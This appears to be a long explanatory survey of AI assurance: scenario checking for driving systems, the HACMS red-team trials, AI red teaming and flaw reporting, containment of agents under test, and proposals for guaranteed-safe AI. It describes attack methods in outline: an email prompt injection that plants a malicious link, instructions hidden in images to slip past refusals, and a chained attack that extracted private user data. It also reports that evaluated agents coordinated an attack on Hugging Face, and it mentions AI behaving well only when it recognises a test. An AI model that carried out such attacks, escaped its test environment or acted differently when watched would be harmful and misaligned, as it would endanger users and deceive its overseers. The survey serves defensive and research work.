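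The difficulty is to define a match, because a Scenic program describes many possible scenes. In one of their examples, a car follows its lane towards a stationary car and changes lane when the gap falls below a threshold, which the program draws at random between 1 and 15 metres. A recording matches if it passes two checks:

1. The program could have produced the opening scene.
2. At every later moment, each road user does something that the program allows, given what has happened so far.

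If the recorded car changes lane with a gap of 20 metres, the recording does not match, because no threshold in the range would have triggered the change. With a gap of 10 metres, the car could either stay in lane or change lane, so a recording of either matches. A matching recording may also contain other road users, such as a pedestrian on the pavement, and may continue after the scenario ends.

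The algorithm translates each road user's behaviour into a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and checks whether the labels match a permitted path through it. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct for the part of Scenic it supports. In their experiments, it was more accurate than leading commercial models that read both images and text, and orders of magnitude faster.

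Searching a dataset of real images for a scenario that failed in simulation can help engineers tell whether the fault lies in the detector or the simulator. If a detector misses a parked car in both the simulated images and the matching real ones, the fault is probably in the detector. If it misses the car only in the simulated images, the fault may come from the way the simulator draws cars. When the search finds no matches, the dataset has no example of the scenario, but the scenario may still happen on real roads. An empty result may also help the engineer decide what data to collect next.

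A recording matches if the program could have produced it, however unlikely that was. The number of matches therefore doesn't show that the program's probabilities are realistic, which a statistical guarantee requires. Wrong labels can also cause wrong matches. Recordings can show whether a detector sees a pedestrian, but if the tested system brakes when the recorded car did not, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

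### A helicopter under attack

The best-known field trial of verified software was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Britain's research agency ARIA now treats as a precedent for verifying AI. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's threat model, in which attackers had complete knowledge of a vehicle, including its design and source code, but no physical access to it. The model also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

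The programme's aircraft were a small quadcopter, on which researchers developed their methods, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A professional red team attacked the vehicles before any changes and again after each phase.

| Trial | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Source code, documents and six weeks | They took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
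| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same, with wireless attacks only | They could not break in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of one part of the onboard software | They destroyed the quadcopter's camera application but could not affect flight |
| Helicopter flight, February 2017 | An infected USB device and rogue camera software on board | Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew safely |

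After phase 1, the developers had proved three properties of the quadcopter. Its software was memory-safe, which rules out attacks that write past the end of an array. The quadcopter discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. Every valid message it received would eventually reach its motor controller. The last property does not cover messages that never arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio.

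Phase 2 relied on seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. The central theorem about seL4 is

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification),

which means that the kernel never does anything that its specification does not allow. Further proofs show that if the system is configured suitably, a program can't change or read another program's data without permission. They do not cover timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret from how long something takes. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years.

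The developers put the quadcopter's camera application and an ordinary copy of Linux in one partition and the critical software in another. They did not verify the camera application or Linux. They gave the red team administrator rights over the Linux partition, and seL4 kept the attackers inside it for six weeks, even when they attacked during a flight.

Six weeks without a break-in is unusually informative because the same procedure had found serious flaws in every original vehicle, but it does not prove that no flaws remain.

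There was also no proof for the whole aircraft. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the complete system remained informal. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues considered this acceptable because the computer had no direct contact with the outside world.

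Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises the programme's "revolutionary advances" but says that vulnerabilities remained in the finished systems. Some were in communications, much of which the programme had excluded from the start. Others arose because non-experts misunderstood what a tool guaranteed.

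The remaining group came from specifications that didn't match what their writers intended. Proving that software meets its specification can't catch this kind of mistake. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its specification used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

DARPA (2025) says parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the HACMS tools. However, the programme's proofs covered only conventional software. The quadcopter's camera application, which looked for objects of a chosen colour, was in the partition that the developers left unverified.

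A neural network could run in such a partition, and seL4 would stop it from overwriting the flight software however badly the network behaved. This is enough if the flight software doesn't use the network's output. But TaxiNet's controller steers by its network's estimates, so a wrong estimate would reach it through a channel that the kernel is supposed to leave open. Klein and colleagues describe the same problem with the helicopter's camera. An attacker who controls the camera can still send false data to the mission software, which has to check what it receives. TaxiNet's controller would need a second source for the aircraft's position, such as satellite navigation, to make this kind of check.

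## Expert attack testing of deployed systems

The red team in the HACMS programme found that some vehicles met their specifications but still behaved in ways nobody had intended. Companies now use red teams to test language models and the products built around them. These systems rarely have specifications complete enough for developers to prove much about how they will behave.

### From penetration tests to AI red teams

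The term "red teaming" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The most similar practice in cybersecurity is the penetration test, in which a system's owner hires skilled hackers to break in and then fixes the weaknesses they used. A red team also imitates a particular kind of attacker.

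The same steps work for a learned system. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A full test of it might go like this:

1. The company and the testers agree on the scope. The testers may attack the assistant and a test mailbox, but not real customers' accounts.
2. They choose a threat model: a scammer who can send the user email but can't log in.
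3. The testers send an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to put a malicious link in its summary.
4. They report the exact email, the model version, the settings and how often the attack worked.
5. The company repairs the product, for example by adding ordinary code that removes links from summaries of strangers' emails.
6. The testers send the email again, along with variations on it.

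The report needs a success rate because a language model can respond differently to the same email each time. Suppose the email worked in 10 of 50 runs before the repair and in none of 50 afterwards. The company can then be 95% confident, by the zero-failure rule, that this email now works less than about 5.8% of the time. This bound does not apply to other emails the scammer might write.

AI red teams also look for failures that no attacker causes, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in distress. But many people now use "red teaming" only for writing hostile prompts. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to cyber red teaming. This narrower use also excludes systems that don't take prompts, such as the braking car.

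### Shared catalogues of attacks

Red teams need a common vocabulary to plan tests and compare results. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It extends an older MITRE catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. ATLAS divides an attack into stages, called tactics, and lists techniques for each. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that two tactics are specific to AI. One covers the attacker's access to the model, which can range from sending it questions to having its weights. The other covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

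In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). By May 2026 it had about 101 techniques, by CyberDefenders' count. MITRE now releases updates monthly and has helped to develop scripted attacks that defenders can run against their own systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Each technique has a maturity level, which shows how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting, so a team with only a week can leave techniques at that level until last.

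*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST to give later standards and practice guides a common language. It covers types of machine learning, the stage of a system's life at which an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, someone who attacks the braking car by putting a sticker on a pedestrian's coat is attacking the finished system, can change only what the camera sees, and may know nothing about the network. Someone who slips wrongly labelled images into the training data attacks much earlier and needs access to that data. Road tests with stickers would probably not reveal the second attack, so a red team that tried only stickers should say so.

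Both documents help a team notice gaps in its plan. But a team could try every technique in ATLAS and still miss an attack that nobody has catalogued.

### Microsoft's first hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, ranging from bare models to assistants with access to tools and private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work for Microsoft and tested its products, describe five cases but don't explain how they chose them or give a total for the failures found or repaired. Their account is therefore good evidence that certain failures happen in commercial products, but it doesn't show how often.

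Expert testers found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones, and sometimes better. Much academic research uses a model's gradients to craft misleading inputs, as DeepXplore does, but this usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. In one case, a model that reads both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture.

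Some of the worst attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions, got the product to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing only the model or only the conventional software would have missed this attack.

In another case, the flaw was outside the model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, and an attacker could use a specially made video file to gain access to internal systems.

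The team also tested for harms to ordinary users. To check an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand. Software can do much of the repetitive work. Microsoft has released PyRIT, a tool that generates attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they relied on human experts.

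When the team tested Phi-3.5, a family of Microsoft language models, its refusals carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although the later stages of its training had been only in English. The team had not yet established whether this holds for languages with much less training text.

### Two communities with different blind spots

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares AI red teaming with the cybersecurity practice it came from, using a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported a team agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software.

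Published papers aren't a fair sample of what red teams do. Microsoft's testers, for example, found the FFmpeg flaw by scanning the services the product used. But the gap is so wide that it probably reflects a real difference in habits. An AI specialist might spend a week rewording prompts for the email assistant while anyone could get into the mailbox by guessing the answer to a password-reset question. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticises current practice for concentrating on the model.

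Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to merge, with cyber teams taking on AI expertise. They also want AI teams to adopt written rules of engagement, which set the scope, the threat model, the testers' legal protection and the timetable for publishing flaws. Opponents reply that AI systems are different in kind and need their own bug bounties and reporting centres, and that cybersecurity's structure could hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or the software. This argument is convincing for the email assistant but less so for the chatbot and the distressed user, where there is no attacker and a psychologist may be more useful than a hacker.

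### No bound on what remains

A more basic criticism is that a red team's report doesn't show how much the team missed. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, find the meaning of the term unclear and argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The choice of tools also limits what a team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* uses the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the doors but make employees suspicious, which makes it harder to test whether staff can be tricked. If the bank is worried about staff being tricked but gives its testers lockpicks, it may end up with a false sense of security.

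Statisticians do have a way to estimate what two searches missed. Suppose that two teams test the same product independently, that one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, and that five are on both lists. The team with 20 flaws found a third of the other team's 15. If every flaw is equally easy to find, it probably found about a third of all flaws, so there are about

20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

The teams found 30 different flaws between them, which leaves an estimated 30 more. But some flaws are harder to find than others. If both teams know the same techniques, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out low, even if the product has a hundred flaws that neither team has the skill to find.

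Contests bring in more attackers, but their results need care too. In the prompt injection contest that *Bounded Agents* cites, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Even that gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had that chance independently, 500 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

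Real attempts aren't independent, and the rate depends on who enters the contest and what they try. It is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter a successful attack.

Red teaming is valuable mainly because it finds failures that no specification anticipated. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures only harms that people have already thought of. Their team connected a language model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice to test whether it could run a scam by talking to the victim. A developer writing a specification for a text model might never have considered that risk. Once a red team has found such a failure, engineers can describe it precisely and use sampling to estimate how often it happens under stated conditions.

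The criticism therefore matters most when a company cites a red team's work as evidence that a product is safe. That claim is close to meaningless unless the company also reports the scope, the threat model, the time spent and the access the testers had.

### Patching code and retraining models

The developers easily repaired the FFmpeg flaw by updating the library and moving it to an isolated environment without network access. A tester can resend the same video file to check that the attack fails, and a programmer can read the changed code to see what else it affects. Patches sometimes introduce new bugs, but a change to a video library is unlikely to alter how a product answers medical questions.

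A model's weights, by contrast, affect its answers to many different inputs at once. Imagine a simple learned filter that blocks a message if

a × h + b × s ≥ 1,

where h measures how much the message resembles known harmful requests and s how much it resembles a story. Training sets the weights a and b. Here are three messages and the score each gets under three versions of the filter:

| Message | h | s | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 | a = 1, b = 0.6 |
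|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 | 1.00, blocked | 0.50, allowed | 1.00, blocked |
| The same request disguised as a story | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40, allowed | 1.00, blocked | 1.00, blocked |
| Harmless summary of a crime novel | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50, allowed | 0.97, allowed | 1.04, blocked |

A red team finds that the original filter, with a = 1 and b = 0, allows the disguised request. The company retrains it and gets a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The filter now blocks the disguised request, so it would pass a retest of the reported flaw, but it allows the plain request. Training on both requests gives a = 1 and b = 0.6, which blocks both but also blocks a harmless message. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, so there are far more ways for it to satisfy every test, but it also has far more inputs that nobody has retested.

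Something similar happened with TaxiNet, which succeeded less often after the researchers added images of the runway crossing to an existing training set.

Retraining can still help. Microsoft's developers attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds, covering a wide range of harms. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. They conclude that the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

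Cybersecurity also has flaws with no general fix. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block the known attacks and add further layers of defence. For AI, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the general weakness separately from each attack that uses it, so that blocking one attack isn't mistaken for fixing the weakness. They also recommend designs that stay secure when the model fails. One such design is FIDES, which blocks a payment to a stranger no matter how persuasive the email is.

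### Reporting flaws from outside

Many people who find flaws don't work for the developer. Bug bounties pay them for reports, and studies of conventional software have found that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, taken from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI.

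Where policies did address AI, they treated different flaws very differently.

| Kind of flaw | How often policies accept reports |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to mislead a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Made-up statements | 17% |

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or unsafe content, so companies tend to exclude the kind of failure that most often becomes public. This may be because paying a bounty for every jailbreak could be expensive and yield only flaws the developer doesn't know how to fix. The study covers written policies, so it doesn't show how companies handle the reports they receive.

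The same flaw may also affect several developers' models. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 prominent reporting systems and found that a researcher who discovers a shared flaw usually has to file a separate report with each company. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the researcher had accessed the model, which developers need to know to repair the flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Only one gave guidance on child abuse material, which may be illegal for a tester to keep or send, even in good faith.

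FLARE-AI is Longpre and colleagues' attempt at a single form for reporting AI flaws. It uses a few questions to classify the flaw, shows only the fields that apply, and can send the same machine-readable report to several developers and databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while designing it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI as a live demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations.

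Testers also need protection from the companies they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that terms of service can forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which covers a lot of ordinary testing. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* extends this protection to account bans.

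In 2022, as CyberScoop recounts, the US Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing her account, and it isn't clear that studying a chatbot's harmful answers counts as security research. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which covers such work at companies that adopt it.

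Public records of flaws in AI systems remain sparse. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on the AI Vulnerability Database's website, all from 2022 and 2023, and notes that the database doesn't cover problems that arise in deployment. MITRE (2024) set up a scheme for companies to share anonymised incidents. The scheme helps defenders who take part, but outsiders can't use it to check a particular company's record.

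### Testing the test environment

In 2026, cyber evaluations at several AI laboratories reached real systems outside the test. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, in July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's technical report and two independent ones. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote one of these, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, after six days at OpenAI's offices. They report that the agents coordinated the attack over several days.

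Testers also need to verify the test environment. In an ordinary red team exercise, rules of engagement keep the testers away from other people's systems, because the testers have agreed to the rules and are answerable for breaking them. An agent under test can't be held to a contract, so code outside the agent has to enforce the limits. That code needs its own specification, for example that nothing sent from the test can reach an address outside an approved list. Engineers can check that the code meets its specification before the evaluation starts, first with harmless test messages and then with a red team that uses a threat model in which the agent is the attacker.

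A leak can also invalidate the result. If an agent gets outside help or information, its score no longer measures what it can do with the resources the testers meant to give it.

Outside investigators need enough access to find the cause of an incident. METR has asked that they be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An environment that contained one model therefore needs to be tested again before the next model is run in it.

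## The proposal to verify general-purpose AI against a world model

Retesting a containment environment for every new model works only while the testers can find the environment's weaknesses before the model does. Some researchers want developers of powerful AI to prove a limit on a system's risk before deploying it, a stricter standard that is closer to the one for aircraft and nuclear power stations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this might work.

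Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also cite distribution shift, undetectable backdoors and attackers more skilled than the testers, and warn that a system able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with a better theory of structures later got the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

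### Model, specification and verifier

Imagine an AI system that decides when a city's electric cars charge. The proposal requires three things besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which predicts how each charging schedule would affect the load on every cable;
- a safety specification, for example that the probability of any cable overloading in the next day is below one in a million;
- a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

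In the formal definition, the AI follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It can return a set because the modeller may know only, for example, that between 60% and 80% of drivers plug in by eight o'clock. The specification ψ gives each policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an overload. The verifier calculates or bounds this score, and the operator deploys the system only if the result lies in a permitted range.

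Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, as in local robustness. It cannot check whether a cable will overload, because that depends on what happens after the output.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are at level 1 and fuzzing is at levels 4 and 5. They consider only the top three levels strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read. They also recommend a monitor that compares the world model with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if the two diverge.

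### From black-box simulators to readable programs

World models have a scale of their own, which runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
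| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Few useful specifications reach level 5, apart from purely mathematical ones such as finding the largest number that divides both 84 and 30.

Dalrymple and colleagues favour probabilistic programs for the middle levels because such programs can combine chance, ordinary code and learned components in a form people can read. Engineers can write them by hand for a car or an aircraft, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models write the programs and people audit them. The result could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thorough the audit is.

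Suppose a language model had written the braking program in the first section. An auditor who read the line `gap = uniform(10, 60)` would see that the program never places a pedestrian less than 10 metres from the car. A neural simulator might have the same flaw, but nobody could find it by reading the weights. The program also leaves out fog and cyclists, and these omissions are harder to notice than a wrong line because the auditor has to think of them first. A program that is easy to read can still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for this approach.

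One remedy is to keep several programs and weight each by how well it explains the data. If T is a program and D the data, then

P(harm) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(harm | T).

For instance, if a program with a weight of 95% gives a collision probability of 0.1%, and another with a weight of 5% gives 2%, the combined probability is 0.195%. The less likely program contributes more than half of that risk, which an engineer who kept only the more likely program would miss. But the sum includes only programs that a person or language model has proposed. The weights would also be approximations in practice, because calculating them exactly is usually infeasible.

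### Hardware that runs only proved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a more radical proposal the year before in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want computer chips to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and they want similar restrictions on drones, factories and laboratory equipment. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus. Under the proposal, the design software would need a proof that its product was safe for people, chips would not run uncertified AI, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without proofs of their own.

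The idea is appealing because, as with certificates for neural networks, checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever produced it. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem if the checker works and its axioms are consistent. The proof may still be about the wrong specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification with AI's help.

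They also call for better verification of probabilistic programs. A drone's lock would need this because nobody can prove that the wind will never blow the drone off course, only that it is unlikely to. Such proofs are still limited to small learned models.

Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of this difficulty because they expect that most deployed systems will not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with a proof. Nobody has done this for a system as capable as a modern language model. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, don't depend on this conversion, because their verifier can check the output of an AI that nobody understands.

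### When the world model is slightly wrong

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. Suppose that a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least

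(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.0001 and the system takes 10,000 steps, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

Even the 37% depends on an assumption about how the steps are related. The probability of an error at each step must be at most ε *given that no error has happened so far*. Independent errors satisfy this. If ε is only the overall probability of an error at each step, all that follows in general is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities:

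P(no error) ≥ 1 − nε = 1 − 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.

This guarantees nothing, and no better general bound exists. If a world model omits a fault that is certain to happen exactly once, at a random step of a 10,000-step run, the probability of an error is 0.0001 at each step, but the model is certain to be wrong at some point. Errors can also cluster. If a faulty map makes the model wrong at every step of one run in 10,000, and the model is right in all the others, the probability at each step is again 0.0001, but 99.99% of runs have no error.

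The assumption matters much less for short runs. With the same ε and 100 steps, both calculations give about 99%. This supports another suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues, to deploy a system for a limited period and then verify it again. The new verification has to include fresh evidence about the world model, or the error probabilities keep adding up across periods.

Someone also has to establish ε. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 independent checks of the model without an error. But an error rate measured on ordinary actions wouldn't apply if the AI searched for plans that the verifier accepts. Among thousands of candidate plans, the ones that look best may be those whose dangers the model overlooks. The AI would then resemble an attacker who chooses inputs, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

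### Harm, people and incomplete data

Critics doubt that anyone could supply an adequate specification or world model for general-purpose AI. Harm is the hardest thing to specify. Advice to take up running is good for most people but dangerous for someone with an undiagnosed heart condition, so a definition of harmful advice would have to account for many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for chatbots and add that an easily measured substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

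Specifications are hard to write even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that it is feasible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but that proving it harms nothing else would require a description of everything it might affect. The commenter gives the example of a program that sends innocent-looking requests to a database server on the internet and triggers a bug that nobody knows about.

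Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many systems need only a narrow specification. A DNA synthesiser, for example, could come with a proof that it won't make certain pathogens. AI could also propose specifications and find cases in which two candidates disagree. They point out that other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what the AI should aim for. This reply is fair for synthesisers and electricity cables, where people can agree on a measure of failure, but it doesn't work for a general assistant. Developers can train an assistant on people's judgements of its answers without defining harm, but they can't write a proof without that definition.

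Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate may be impossible. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists all the actions a person might take without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever the person does.

Allowing for the worst case would force the braking car to drive slowly near pedestrians. Suppose that a pedestrian on the pavement, 2 metres from the car's path, may step out at any moment at up to 2 metres per second. She could reach the car's path in one second, so the car must be able to stop within that time. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it can travel at no more than 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres an hour. The car would have to slow to that speed whenever it passed a pedestrian that close.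 An engineer can allow higher speeds by assuming that people look before they step out, but the proof then fails for anyone who doesn't.

Dickson's own objections are that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules, software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Proving that a new molecule was safe for a patient, for example, would require knowing a great deal about the current state of her body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some of these proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

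Omohundro replies in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists do know the laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own reliable models. He also stresses that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter objects that someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely instead on measurements and on approximations suited to particular problems. Omohundro's point about design is his stronger one. It applies to locks, chips and cables, but not to the human body, which nobody designed to be verifiable.

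Dalrymple and colleagues' general answer is to include the uncertainty in the world model, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is sound for uncertainty the modeller knows about. If the starting state is unknown, the verifier can consider every possible starting state, although it may be unable to prove anything useful.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But that AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, where no auditor could read it. They note that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

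The verifier may also have limits. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces both theoretical and practical barriers, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, though many useful cases may still be solvable, as they are in the neural-network competition.

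What remains of the proposal is most convincing for systems with a narrow task, measurable failures and an engineered environment. People most want a guarantee for assistants that talk to anyone about any subject, where the proposal is least convincing.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple was its first director. Under the original thesis, from early 2024, the programme would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, then use that success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

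The programme had three strands. One would build languages and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects in this strand, including work on supermartingale certificates and probabilistic programs. The machine-learning strand would give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the AI that would use these tools. The applications strand would test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

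Nine application teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to use reinforcement learning to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted reinforcement learning because it lacked safety guarantees. Another Oxford team planned to use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to verify AI that analyses business processes.

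ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. He proposed broadening the tools instead, and suggested a formally verified firewall to demonstrate them.

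ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications, such as energy networks, and moved the focus to cybersecurity. The first-round projects could run to their scheduled end. ARIA's stated reason is that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper reduces the risk much less if people can get an equally powerful model without one. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

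Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, confirms that the £18 million went to the tools. It also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand expert attack. Physical systems and scientific models remain longer-term goals, but the programme ends in late 2027.

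The programme changed course because AI was advancing quickly and the politics had become less favourable, not because the original approach had failed a test. As a result, ARIA has put off what would have been the most informative test of the idea, in which a powerful AI would run a physical system through a gatekeeper to show whether the guarantee holds.

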